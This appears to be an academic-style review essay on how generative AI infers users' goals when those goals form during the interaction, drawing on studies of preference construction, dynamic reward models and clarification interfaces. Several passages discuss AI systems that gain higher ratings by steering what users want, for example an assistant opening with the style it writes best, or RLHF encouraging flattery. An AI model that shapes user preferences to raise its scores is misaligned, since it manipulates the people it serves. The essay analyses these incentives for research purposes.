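Users who reject a suggestion may still keep part of it. *Intent Tagging* (2025) studied a tool that offers short labelled suggestions, or tags, which users can keep or edit. Users often took inspiration from a suggested tag but changed its value to fit what they had in mind. Suppose the tool offers the essay writer "mood: wistful" and they change it to "mood: dry". The suggestion still led them to choose a mood, which they might otherwise have left open.

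### The result that would decide

The coin-toss experiment needs a second stage to separate the two views. After people finish revising, each would see two complete versions of their own essay, one restrained and one comic, with the same facts and equally good prose. They could switch without extra work, and a week later they would choose again. The first choice lets people with a latent taste recognise an option that never appeared in their own drafts, and the week's delay before the second gives a passing influence time to fade.

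| Groups' goals after revising | After seeing both versions | A week later | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart | Together | Together | A latent goal that some drafts hadn't reached |
| Apart | Apart | Together | An influence that faded |
| Apart | Apart | Apart | A goal made during the work |
| Together | Together | Together | A latent goal, if it holds with both assistants |

The third row would be the best evidence for construction, but some people may stick with a version because they have worked on it. Researchers could check this by asking everyone, before showing any new drafts, what tone they would like for an essay about a different lesson. If the groups gave different answers, effort spent on the first essay couldn't be the reason. If they gave the same answer, people might have formed a goal for the first essay without acquiring a general taste.

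It would also help to have people rate sample openings in both tones before they begin. If the first draft's tone affects the final choice only among people who rated the two about equally, the draft has just broken ties, as Simonson's argument about inherent preferences would predict. If people who clearly preferred restraint at the start choose comedy a week after a comic first draft, while similar people who started with a restrained draft don't, that would be strong evidence against the discovery view.

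The experiment would need about 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one in Jakesch and colleagues' survey, 35% against 45%. The 25 people per group in Kim and colleagues' writing study would be enough to detect only a very large difference.

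## What happens to intent inference when the goal is not fixed

A system can't run this experiment on its user mid-conversation, because it has only one history of drafts and reactions. If the system assumes a fixed goal when the drafts helped form that goal, it can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still become confident about a goal the user never had.

### One writer, two confident answers

In a hypothetical case, a system can write an essay in a restrained tone (A) or a comic one (B). It assumes the writer prefers one of the two, with equal odds for each. Someone with such a preference accepts a draft in their preferred tone 70% of the time and a draft in the other tone 30% of the time. In fact, the writer starts with no preference and becomes attached to whichever tone comes first.

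The system opens with A, and the writer accepts that draft and two more in A. The probability of three acceptances is 0.7³ = 0.343 if the writer prefers A and 0.3³ = 0.027 if they prefer B. The system's confidence in A is therefore 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%. If it had opened with B, the same writer would have accepted three B drafts, and the system would have been 93% confident in B. In both cases, the system infers a goal that the writer didn't have beforehand.

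More evidence makes this worse. Suppose the writer settles into accepting 70% of A drafts, and accepts 14 out of 20. The system's confidence in A is then 99.9%. Its forecasts would also be accurate, since it predicts that the writer will accept 70% of A drafts and they do. A developer who tested how well the system predicts the next choice would find nothing wrong.

Adding a third hypothesis, that the writer prefers whatever came first, does not let the system distinguish a preference for A from attachment to A. Writers of both kinds react to drafts in the same way. Suppose the system initially gives the attachment hypothesis a probability of 20% and preferences for A and B 40% each. After three accepted A drafts, the probabilities are 63% for a preference for A, 32% for attachment and 5% for a preference for B. The ratio of the first two is still two to one, and further drafts will not change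 it.

The system can try again on the writer's next essay. If it starts with a B draft and the writer accepts it, the probability of attachment rises from 32% to 50%. This works only if attachment doesn't carry over from one essay to the next.

The error can also spread from one user to many. Suppose half of all writers become attached to the first tone they see, and the others have firm tastes, split evenly between restraint and comedy. If the system opens every essay with restraint, 75% of writers end up with restraint. A developer who set the system's prior from these results would conclude that most people want restraint and that opening with it was a good choice. If the system had opened with comedy, the results would have favored comedy by the same margin.

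### Treating change as learning

The smallest repair keeps the goal fixed and supposes that the writer doesn't know it yet, as in Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit. The writer has a true reward function, R*, which gives the worth of each tone, and an estimate of it at time t, R̂ₜ. They choose according to the estimate, which improves as they read more drafts. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) express the improvement as a limit on the total error over T choices:

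‖R̂₁ − R*‖ + … + ‖R̂_T − R*‖ ≤ f(T)

Here ‖R̂ₜ − R*‖ is the largest error in the estimate for any option, and f(T) grows more slowly than T, so the average error shrinks toward zero.

To infer R* from such a person, the system has to simulate how they learn. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, work out for each candidate goal what someone with that goal would have learned from the outcomes so far, and therefore what they would probably do next. Giles and Chan then compare these predictions with what the observed person did.

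Their smallest example shows why this can help. A person chooses between two actions. One leads to an apple and the other to a banana, but with some probability the fruits are swapped. If that probability is one half, the actions are equivalent, so someone who already understands them has no reason to favour either, and we can't tell from their choices which fruit they like. But if someone who is still learning happens to get an apple from their first action, they will tend to repeat it if they like apples and switch if they like bananas. Similarly, what the essay writer asks for after reading a comic paragraph may be more informative than anything in their original request.

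An observer can infer a person's goals poorly if it ignores that the person is still learning. In another of Giles and Chan's simulations, a simulated person moved around a 5 × 5 grid with two rewarding squares. The squares' values could combine in 25 ways, so an observer started by giving each combination a probability of 4%. When the person was learning but the observer assumed that they weren't, it gave the right combination a probability barely above 4% even after 181 attempts. Observers that allowed for learning but were wrong about exactly how the person learned usually did much better.

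The method also needs people to try more than one thing. Suppose the writer accepts restraint every time. Restraint might be worth 1 to them and comedy 0, or each might be worth 0.5. Both fit the behaviour, so no method can tell which is right, however many times the writer makes the same choice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this example to prove that a system watching someone who merely learns to choose well can't, in general, find out more than which option that person likes best. It can learn more if the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule, and so occasionally picks options they like less. With β = 2, for example, someone who chooses restraint over comedy 73% of the time values restraint about 0.5 more.

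This repair works well for people who are finding out what they like, and it keeps nearly all of the existing method. But it can't represent the hypothetical writer, because the system would conclude that the writer had discovered an existing taste for whichever tone they started with. A reward function that assigns both tones equal value comes closer to the truth, but it doesn't explain why a writer who has become attached to one tone would mind switching to the other.

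### Letting the system's actions change the reward

To represent that writer, the reward has to be able to change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. They replace the single reward function with a family, R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how they evaluate things, including their beliefs and emotions. The rule for change becomes

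T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability that the world and the person will next be in states sₜ₊₁ and θₜ₊₁, given their present states and the system's action aₜ. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting model a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP).

The invented writer fits this model easily. Their cognitive state is undecided, attached to A, or attached to B, and the first draft moves them from undecided to one of the other two. A system with this model would treat its opening draft as something that affects the writer's taste as well as a source of evidence.

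The system would still have to choose whether to show draft A or draft B first, and the model doesn't determine which. Carroll and colleagues call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) normatively ambiguous if no single way of acting is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. A writer would want the system to have opened with whichever draft they became attached to.

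Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first and at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. Most people would say that only Bob's original preference should count. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. One could imagine a student who hates the first month of violin lessons and later loves playing. The numbers therefore aren't always enough to determine which preference should count, and someone has to make a moral judgment about the case.

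Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows the possible reward functions and how its actions move people between them. A generative AI system would need to know how many writers become attached to a first draft, and how strongly, which is difficult in practice. Carroll and colleagues argue that the assumption strengthens their conclusion, since choosing between tastes remains hard even for a system that knows all this.

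### Which taste counts as success

In another invented case, the essay writer starts out preferring restraint. An assistant could write three restrained drafts, three comic ones that make fun of the friend, or a mixture. Reading the comic drafts makes the writer prefer them, until the friend reads the published essay. The table gives the three drafts' average rating out of 10, judged by the writer's taste at different times.

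| Whose taste rates the drafts | All restrained | All comic | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer's at the start | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| The writer's as each draft arrives | 6 | 7 | 6.3 |
| The writer's at the end of the session | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| The writer's a year later | 6 | 4 | 9 |

The assistant should write restrained drafts if it follows the writer's initial taste. It should write comic drafts if it follows the current taste (with ratings of 2, 9 and 10 for the comic drafts) or the final one, and offer a mixture if it follows the taste the writer endorses a year later.

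A system that optimises for a user's initial taste can still have reason to change that taste, even though it ignores later tastes. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that maximises reward by his initial taste would motivate him to become a poet and keep him at it, although he would then rate every day of it at −10. Using the initial taste can also lock people into the views they start with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the best policy by his initial taste is to keep him one, and to draw him back if he starts to have doubts.

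Judging each response by the user's taste at the time matches how people experience a conversation, but it rewards the system for influencing the user if the interaction lasts long enough. Exposing Bob to conspiracy theories earns −100 the first time and +100 every time after that, so over three rounds the total is +100. Shortening the period over which the system adds up rewards can remove this incentive, but it can also hide harms from influence that take longer to appear. For example, clickbait gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later, so a system that considers only the next click will choose it.

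A later, considered judgment seems the most attractive because it lets the writer learn from the drafts and doesn't depend on their mood at the end of a session. But nobody has that judgment when the assistant must act, and it can change over time. The writer might regret the comic essay after a week, when the friend is angry, and be proud of it after ten years. The assistant may also have shaped the later judgment, since a writer who has published an essay has reasons to keep liking it.

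Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. Two are based on how people's tastes would have evolved without the system, which for the essay means what the writer would have come to want by writing alone. These two limit the system's influence, but they also give up much of the benefit, since a writer may use an assistant partly to arrive at something they wouldn't have reached alone.

Another, which they call ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as the system doing nothing, judged by every taste the person could come to have. It then excludes any allowed policy if another is better by one of those tastes and at least as good by all the others. They describe its main weakness as excessive caution, because for someone like Bob it allows only inaction.

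For the essay, the rule may have the opposite problem. In the first invented case, even someone attached to B accepts 30% of A drafts. If a rejected draft does little harm, any draft is better than none by either taste, so the system may open with A or B under the rule. Neither opening is better by both tastes, so the rule doesn't determine which one to use. It would prevent a system from doing something a writer might come to hate, but the system could still decide which acceptable tone the writer ends up wanting.

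### Why a system might make the goal easier to meet

Developers often judge an assistant by how satisfied users are at the end of an interaction. An assistant can raise satisfaction by doing better work or by leading users to want something it already does well.

As another invented example, suppose a model writes good comic prose and mediocre restrained prose. Writers who end up wanting comedy rate their essays 9 out of 10, and those who end up wanting restraint rate theirs 5. If some writers come to prefer whichever style they see first, the model will get higher ratings when it opens with a comic draft. Training on final ratings would then reinforce comic openings. This could happen without anyone intending it, and without the model having any concept of manipulation, because training favours the openings that came before high ratings.

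Judging by the final taste creates this incentive sooner than judging by the current one. Bob's first exposure to conspiracy theories counts as −100 if he rates it at the time but +100 if he rates it afterwards, so the system is rewarded for influencing him even in a single round. Carroll and colleagues argue that RLHF can resemble this objective, because people judge the responses after reading them. They suggest this may help explain why models flatter people or sound more authoritative than they should.

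The choice of yardstick matters for tests with simulated users as well. Consider two assistants that write equally well, and say that half of all writers would pick each tone if given the choice. One assistant always opens with a comic draft. The other lets the user pick between two short openings. Their scores depend on how the simulated user works:

| Simulated user | Always opens with comedy | Lets the user pick |
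|---|---|---|
| Has a fixed taste and revises until the tone fits | 7 | 7 |
| Becomes attached to the first draft | 9 | 7 |

With fixed tastes, half the users end up with comedy and half with restraint whichever assistant they have, so both assistants average 7. Wu and colleagues' training and Kim and colleagues' simulator both use this kind of user. Because an assistant can't gain in these simulators by changing what the user wants, they are safer to train on, but a good score in them is no evidence that the assistant leaves real users' goals alone.

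When users become attached, the test ranks the first assistant higher because that assistant steers them. Making simulated users more realistic without changing the score could therefore make the training worse. A better test would run the same simulated user with several different openings and report how often the final goal changes. It could also rate each result by a taste that the tested assistant did not help form, such as the one the same user develops with the other assistant. Developers would still have to choose how easily the simulated users change their minds, and without data from people that choice would be a guess.

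Assuming that a user's tastes are fixed also causes problems in training. Carroll and colleagues imagine developers who learn a reward model from a man named Charlie and use it to train a therapy chatbot in simulated conversations. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers learn the reward model, the chatbot will learn to encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

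### Aiming at something other than preferences

If every measure based on preferences has this problem, the system could aim at something else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system shouldn't aim to satisfy a person's preferences, because those preferences change and depend on context. They say it should instead meet the standards of its role, whether that is general assistant or something narrower.

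Their argument rests on an account of where preferences come from, which divides a decision into three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. First, a person judges the options by several distinct concepts. The essay writer might judge a comic draft and a restrained one by how honest, how lively and how fair to the friend each is. Then the person weighs these judgments against each other, as far as they can, to rank the options. Finally, they choose based on that ranking. On this account, people construct their preferences at the second stage, though the values they use may be much older.

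The second stage can be incomplete. The comic draft may be livelier and the restrained one fairer to the friend, and the writer may have no view about how to weigh one against the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, in which neither option is better but they aren't equally good either. If the drafts were equally good, cutting one weak joke from the comic draft should make the writer prefer it, but with a preferential gap they may still be unable to choose.

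A single reward function can't represent a gap, because it gives each draft a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention alternatives that can, including a separate score for each value and a range of scores instead of a single score. A system that used these could represent a writer as undecided, which neither hypothesis in the first invented case allows.

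Another advantage of role standards is that the system can't meet them by changing the user's mind, as it could with any preference-based standard. A good editor would warn the writer that the comic draft exposes the friend, even if the writer is delighted with it. An assistant held to the same standard would fail if it gave no warning, however high the user's final rating.

It is hard to determine what the standards require. Editors disagree about how far to push a client, and a standard such as "help the writer to write the essay they want" depends on preferences again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected should negotiate the standards, but someone would still have to judge whether each response meets them. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Many standards also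 don't settle whether to choose restraint or comedy when both drafts are honest and fair. They usefully limit how the assistant may influence that choice, but the writer still has to make it.

### Setting limits on how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want and propose to control how. Their approach, *Constructive Alignment*, treats the person's preferences θₜ and beliefs bₜ as parts of a system that changes over time, along with the state of the world xₜ:

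(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

This formulation, unlike the DR-MDP, separates the system's action aₜ from the interaction structure mₜ, which covers how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. In the essay example, aₜ might be the text of a restrained draft and mₜ the decision to show it alone or beside a comic one. The separation is useful because the people who train the model determine most of what it writes, while designers usually decide how many drafts appear on the screen.

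The system then tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- The system should not cause lasting conflict between someone's immediate wants and their longer-term commitments.
- At the end of the period, the person should not wish that things had gone differently.
- The system should not change the person's preferences too much or too quickly compared with a baseline.
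- The system should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The last of these handles the invented writer fairly well, because a system that was unsure whether the writer had a preference would avoid committing to one tone after a single acceptance. The second constraint doesn't help much, because a writer who has become attached to A will look back on the conversation with approval. That approval depends on the writer's final taste, so using it as a limit has the same weakness as using the final taste as a target.

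The method would therefore have to rely mostly on the constraint on influence. Kanwal and Tran measure influence as the distance between a person's expected preferences after using the system and their expected preferences under the baseline. Suppose the writer's preference is their chance of accepting an A draft, and that it would have stayed at 50% without the system. Opening with A raises it to 70%, a shift of 20 points. But if the system tosses a coin to choose the opening, the writer is equally likely to end at 70% or 30%. Their expected preference is still 50%, so the measured influence is zero, although the system is certain to shift the writer by 20 points in one direction or the other.

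Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the whole range of possible outcomes, which would catch this. But the comparison would miss a case in which the writer, working alone, would have become attached to whichever tone they happened to try first. The range of outcomes would be the same with or without the system, even though the coin decided this writer's tone. It is unclear whether that counts as objectionable influence. Without the system, the writer's first attempt would also have been partly chance, but it would have been their own.

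The choice of baseline is a problem for any such measure. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline for education, and note that comparing the system with no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. For the essay, the baseline could be writing alone, working with a human editor or using a different model, and the measured influence would differ with each. They leave the choice of baseline, how to measure the distance and how much change to allow as research questions. The system would also still have to estimate preferences, beliefs and well-being from what the person types, which is the problem that intent inference had to begin with. For now, the framework is mainly useful because it requires designers to state which changes in their users they consider acceptable.

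### When a fixed target is good enough

All four repairs add a lot of complexity, and many tasks don't need it. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that ratings always express real preferences, but they accept that treating them as stable preferences is a reasonable approximation under three conditions: people agree on what they are judging, they already had a lasting view of it, and the way of asking doesn't distort that view. A request for last month's unpaid invoices meets all three conditions, and a request to correct the spelling in a finished essay probably does too.

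Kanwal and Tran similarly concede that simple models of preference may be adequate for systems with limited and passing influence. They think the requirements should become stricter as a system becomes more persistent and personal.

The approximation can also be useful when the preference isn't stable. Ghafouri and colleagues consider a rater who prefers one response to another in 75% of contexts, and accept that it can be defensible to train on this as a weak preference. Similarly, within a single conversation, if the invented writer has become attached to A, a system that is 93% confident in A will write them another A draft, and they will probably like it. The system is wrong about the past, but it takes the same next action as it would if it knew the truth.

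The argument assumes that the task is short and that the system won't reuse the result. Many assistants now remember their users between conversations. Suppose the system stores "prefers restrained prose" after the first essay and opens the next ten in the same tone. If the writer keeps accepting 70% of those drafts, the stored preference will seem better supported with each acceptance, and the writer will never see the comic opening that might have shown the preference to be an accident. It would be safer to store what happened, such as "accepted three restrained drafts of one essay and saw no others." Storing this takes little more space and avoids assuming more about the writer's taste than the evidence supports.

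## Whether a system should ask, show options or produce a draft

When a user asks for a personal essay, an assistant can ask about the tone, show several short openings, or write a full draft in a tone it chooses. Asking suits the elicitation view, while showing options suits both the discovery and construction views. The construction view also gives a reason to make the options differ widely, since a narrow set would settle part of the goal before the writer had any say.

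A single request can call for all three responses. If a writer wants help with an essay about a lesson they learned, the assistant has to ask which lesson, because sample openings are unlikely to mention something as particular as a friend's unpaid loan. It can show contrasting openings if the writer hasn't settled on a tone, and it can choose the number of paragraphs itself when it writes the draft.

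### How systems respond now

Ram and colleagues found that designers roughly follow this pattern. They recorded how 198 systems, taken from research papers published between 2016 and 2026, deal with the details that users leave open.

| State of the detail | What systems usually do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underconstrained | Fill in a default that the user can change, or turn the open detail into a control | Sonora, which builds 3D soundscapes, chooses the volume and position of a sound |
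| Underexpressed | Propose an interpretation to confirm or correct, ask a targeted question, or accept an example | Gensors, which lets people define what a sensor should notice, accepts annotated images |
| Indeterminate | Generate candidates or ask exploratory questions | StoryEnsemble generates varied personas, problems and solutions, and each selection shapes the next step |

Systems that let users pick from a set of options can differ in whether they depend on users already knowing what they want. VIVID turns lecture videos into teaching dialogues. It generates four versions, and the instructor picks the one closest to what they already intended. PersonaFlow simulates experts who comment on a research topic, and the perspectives the researcher keeps determine how the idea develops. If none of the four dialogues is right, the instructor will notice, though VIVID gives them no way to supply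 the missing one. A researcher using PersonaFlow may never find out that a useful perspective was missing.

For all three kinds of detail, most systems generate something first and have the user react to it. Ram and colleagues think this is partly because generating candidates has become so easy, and they object that designers fall back on this approach even when people know what they want. For example, someone who wants a 500-word letter addressed to their friend would rather say so than read three drafts to find the closest one.

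The pairing of mechanisms with kinds of detail reflects designers' assumptions and provides little evidence about whether users do better when the two match. The review included only open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, so unsettled goals are probably more common in it than among all requests to AI systems.

### Tentative and firm wishes

Almost all of the systems give everything the user says the same weight, whether it is a tentative idea or a firm requirement. If the essay writer types "maybe a unique tone?" and then "my friend must stay anonymous", a system that treats the two remarks alike will either rewrite the whole essay because of a passing thought or restore the friend's name three drafts later.

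How firmly a person holds a wish is separate from how well the system understands it. An assistant could be almost certain that a writer is asking for a blunter ending while the writer is only considering it. Ram and colleagues suggest that a system should preview the result of a clear but weakly held wish and carry out a firm one. Users could also mark a wish as provisional, or commit to some parts of a request and leave the rest open. No study in the review had built these proposals into a working system and tested them, and they depend on users keeping the marks up to date. Someone who marked restraint as provisional on Monday may have built the whole essay around it by Thursday without changing the mark.

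### Several options at once, or one after another

Some of the best evidence for working with several options at once comes from people who made the options themselves. In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (Dow, Glassco and colleagues, 2010), 33 people, none of them professional designers, each created a web advertisement for a magazine. Everyone made five prototypes and a final version, with the same amount of time and feedback. One group received feedback after each prototype. The other made three prototypes before receiving feedback on all of them, then two more before receiving feedback on those.

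| Measure | Three, then two | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per million times shown | 445 | 398 |
| Expert rating, out of 50 | 24.4 | 21.7 |
| Similarity of a person's own ads, on a 7-point scale | 2.78 | 3.25 |
| Gain in confidence, on a 20-point scale | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| People who took the feedback as negative | 0 of 16 | 8 of 17 |

One person in the group that made advertisements one at a time said they "pretty much stuck with the same idea". People with only one advertisement to defend may also have taken criticism of it personally.

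The gains in quality were modest, and the difference in expert ratings was of borderline statistical significance. People whose prototypes varied more did not get more clicks or higher ratings, so variety alone doesn't explain the result. Dow and colleagues suggest that people learned what makes an ad work by seeing feedback on several ads side by side. Someone who receives three openings from a model hasn't written any of them and gets no expert critique, so they may learn less from comparing them. Clicks also don't measure whether designers ended up with the ads they wanted.

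*Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* reports similar benefits for physical design, namely greater success, more confidence and less anxiety. Participants seemed largely unaware of these benefits. If the same is true of writing, people may not ask for options when options would help, and their satisfaction ratings may not reflect the benefits.

### Letting people say where to vary

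Showing several options works badly if they vary in the wrong respect. Luminate, a 2024 system, suggests dimensions along which results could differ and organises its outputs by them. For the essay, these might be tone, structure and point of view. Choi and colleagues point out that such systems offer categories to choose from but don't let the user set how much the results should vary. Designers in their preliminary study had struggled to control this and got images that were either almost random or nearly identical.

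The tool IdeaBlocks has a control for each part of a request. A designer working on a mascot picks a property such as the character, gives it a direction such as music, and moves a slider towards typical or atypical results. In a comparison with 12 designers, they explored 2.13 times as many images with IdeaBlocks as with a more basic interface in the same time, and the images were 12.5% more varied by an automatic measure. This is good evidence that the controls widen a search, but weaker evidence that they help people settle on something, because designers who explore more images also have more to judge.

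*Intent Tagging* presents IntentTagger, a system for making slides in which a request is made up of tags that can each be vague or exact. Users who have settled only some details therefore don't have to describe the whole request at one level of precision. Someone could fix the audience as new employees and leave the visual style at "playful", and the system would then need to offer alternatives only for the style. The paper reports both benefits and difficulties from a study with twelve people.

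### Questions made of pictures

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks questions and shows pictures as possible answers. When someone requests an app icon for hiking, for example, the system asks what the main element should be and shows a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail. The user clicks on one, and the system adds the answer to an editable list of requirements. It generates the pictures from the same random starting point and changes only the wording about the feature in question, so that they differ as little as possible in other ways.

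To choose a question, the system multiplies its uncertainty about a feature by an estimate of how much the feature matters to the result. In the essay example, suppose the uncertainty about tone is 1.49 bits, as before, and tone has a weight of 0.9, which gives a score of 1.34. The number of paragraphs might have a higher uncertainty of 2 bits but a weight of only 0.1, which gives 0.2. The system would ask about tone and leave the number of paragraphs to a default, so the weight is a way of handling underconstrained details. Like the earlier calculation, this one can't represent a writer with no tone in mind.

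Wen and colleagues had 128 people make an image of their own design, half with this system and half by writing and revising prompts. Those who answered picture questions gave 19.8% higher ratings for how well the result and the process matched their intentions (21.84 against 18.23 out of 28). They needed 4.9 rounds of image generation on average, compared with 8.1 for those who wrote prompts, and the two groups reported about the same workload.

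The comparison doesn't show that pictures are better than words, because nobody answered the same questions without pictures. A separate test with simulated users suggests that much of the benefit came from asking questions at all. On professional design tasks, similarity to the target image rose from 0.47 with the original prompt to 0.60 when a language model chose the questions by its own judgement, and to 0.61 when the system used the calculation to choose them.

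Participants picked "Other" in fewer than 5% of their answers, and 46 of the 64 people who had the option never used it. Wen and colleagues note that the options may have covered what people wanted, or that typing an answer may have been too much trouble. If preferences form during the interaction, people may also have come to want one of the options they were shown. One participant said that the question about lighting "made me realize I cared about that", which sounds like discovering an existing preference. But Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes preferences already exist, and they recommend other approaches for purely exploratory work.

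### What asking does to the reader

There is also some evidence for asking before answering. In *CLARA* (2026), six people used three systems to rearrange a desk, a floor and a kitchen in images. They gave notably lower ratings, for matching their intent and for satisfaction, to a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 that didn't ask for clarification. A study of six people can't establish much, but the result agrees with CollabLLM's larger study.

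In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after a system asks questions. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock, each with three firm requirements. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves, while the others got an answer immediately. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke one of the stated requirements, such as having the lock installed within a week.

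| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also accepted more answers, which was partly reasonable because the answers followed their stated preferences, while the other group got a preference picked at random. But they also accepted more answers that broke a requirement. Among those who had answered questions, 60% accepted the answer when the error was in a part the questions had covered, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They named the error in 23% of answers when it was in a covered part and 37% when it was elsewhere. Someone who has just told the assistant that they want to fit the lock themselves may see that the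 answer allows for this but not notice that the lock will take two weeks to arrive.

A study that measured only satisfaction could easily miss this drawback. Similarly, the essay writer might say they want restraint, get a restrained draft, and overlook that it names the friend.

Zheng and colleagues compared asking questions with answering immediately, and Wen and colleagues compared picture questions with ordinary prompting. Neither study gave one group questions in words and another group examples. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, options worked better than open questions, but only for users who could not answer open questions.

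### When options get in the way

Showing options also has drawbacks. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants found them "overwhelming", and people with many alternatives tend to reject most of them because of a single feature. Three essays that differ only in a few adjectives take three times as long to read as one, and the writer learns almost nothing from comparing them. Options that differ in everything are also hard to learn from, because a writer who prefers the second can't tell whether they liked its tone, structure or first sentence. Wen and colleagues' method of changing one feature at a time helps, but it requires more questions. Participants found only 53% of those questions useful, and a few wanted to skip some.

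A full draft avoids these choices, but the writer can become attached to it too early. Because it looks finished, the writer may start correcting sentences before asking whether the essay should have this form. Chier and colleagues designed Mylar to make that less likely. It stores an artist's work separately from the layouts that present it, so the artist can discard a layout without losing any work, and earlier layouts stay available beside new ones. An assistant could do the same for the essay by saving the facts of the story separately from each version. Short, rough openings would also be easier to reject than three polished pages, although none of these studies tested whether roughness makes a difference.

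*Feedforward in Generative AI* (Min and Xia, 2025) describes an option between asking a question and producing a draft. When the user pauses while typing a prompt, the interface shows an outline of the answer the model would give and a small map of its length. The user can delete a section or change the prompt before the model writes anything. Min and Xia also describe a formality slider that would show example phrases as it moves. Both are design sketches without user tests. An outline would show the essay writer that the draft would end with a moral, but it would reveal little about tone, which the slider's example phrases would show better.

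Questions and options delay people who know exactly what they want. They can reasonably expect a draft when they have specified one, and a system should let them skip the questions.

### Telling which state a user is in

The right response depends on the user's state, which a system can't tell from the prompt. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes CLAM, a method that classifies whether a request is ambiguous and asks a question only if it is. That doesn't help here, because the essay request is ambiguous whichever state its writer is in. Another system, A-MPQC, switches between free-response, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions as the user answers or rejects them. That helps people who find a question too much effort, but it would also get an answer from someone who has no view, since a person can always click yes or no.

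A more direct method is to let the user choose from three replies: they have something in mind, anything is fine, or they would like to see some examples. People will sometimes choose the wrong reply, but their reactions to contrasting samples would help correct the mistake. A writer who already has a tone in mind should reject most of the samples and be able to say what is missing, while one who has no preference should accept nearly all of them. A writer who is still deciding might like parts of two samples and give a different reason each time.

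Those reactions are useful only up to a point, because the system can't tell a writer who has become attached to the first sample from one who always preferred it. It should therefore ask before it shows anything. Once the writer has read a restrained opening, the system can no longer find out what they would have said beforehand.

It is much less clear how well systems can make these distinctions. The simulated users in *Learning to Clarify*'s image-generation tests had access to the intended image, and Wen and colleagues' simulated users had a target image or a written brief. Because all these users had a goal, a good score can't show that a system would recognise a person without one. Ram and colleagues propose that a system should continuously estimate the user's state and, as the goal becomes clearer, move from varied candidates to specific controls and then to confirmation. Most of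 the systems they reviewed use a single mechanism throughout.

### The essay at two turns

Suppose that asking about tone takes the writer q minutes and reading three sample openings takes s minutes. If the question fails, the assistant shows the samples anyway. With a probability p that it fails, asking first takes q + ps minutes on average, so it is quicker than going straight to the samples when

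q < (1 − p) × s

Suppose the question takes half a minute, the samples take a minute and a half, and the assistant initially puts the chance of a failed question at 20%. Asking first then takes 0.8 minutes on average, including the time for samples if the question fails, compared with 1.5 minutes for showing samples first. The assistant should ask which lesson the writer means and whether they already have a tone in mind, and choose the length itself. A complete draft would be the better first response only if the writer probably didn't care about the tone or had asked to see one immediately.

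Two turns later, the writer has read a neutral draft, suggested "maybe a unique tone?" and answered a question about it with "not sure, something different". The chance that another question would fail is now perhaps 80%. Asking again would take 1.7 minutes on average, including the time to read samples if the question failed. Showing the samples now is quicker unless they take more than two and a half minutes to read. The time saved is small, but the writer would also avoid the annoyance of hearing the same question twice.

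The samples should tell the same part of the story, perhaps the day the friend stopped answering messages, in about eighty words each. One could be restrained, one comic at the writer's own expense and one openly hurt. None should be close to the neutral draft the writer has already rejected. The assistant should show them in random order and make it as easy to reject all three as to pick one. The formula doesn't account for the samples' influence on the writer, and random order only stops the assistant from favouring the same tone every time.

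If the writer picks the restrained opening, the assistant can treat that choice as a tentative preference. It could extend the opening by a page, keep the other two available, and wait for a reaction before writing the rest. When the essay is nearly done, the assistant should list the firm requirements, such as the friend's anonymity, beside the text, because a writer who has answered several questions about tone may no longer be checking for the friend's name.
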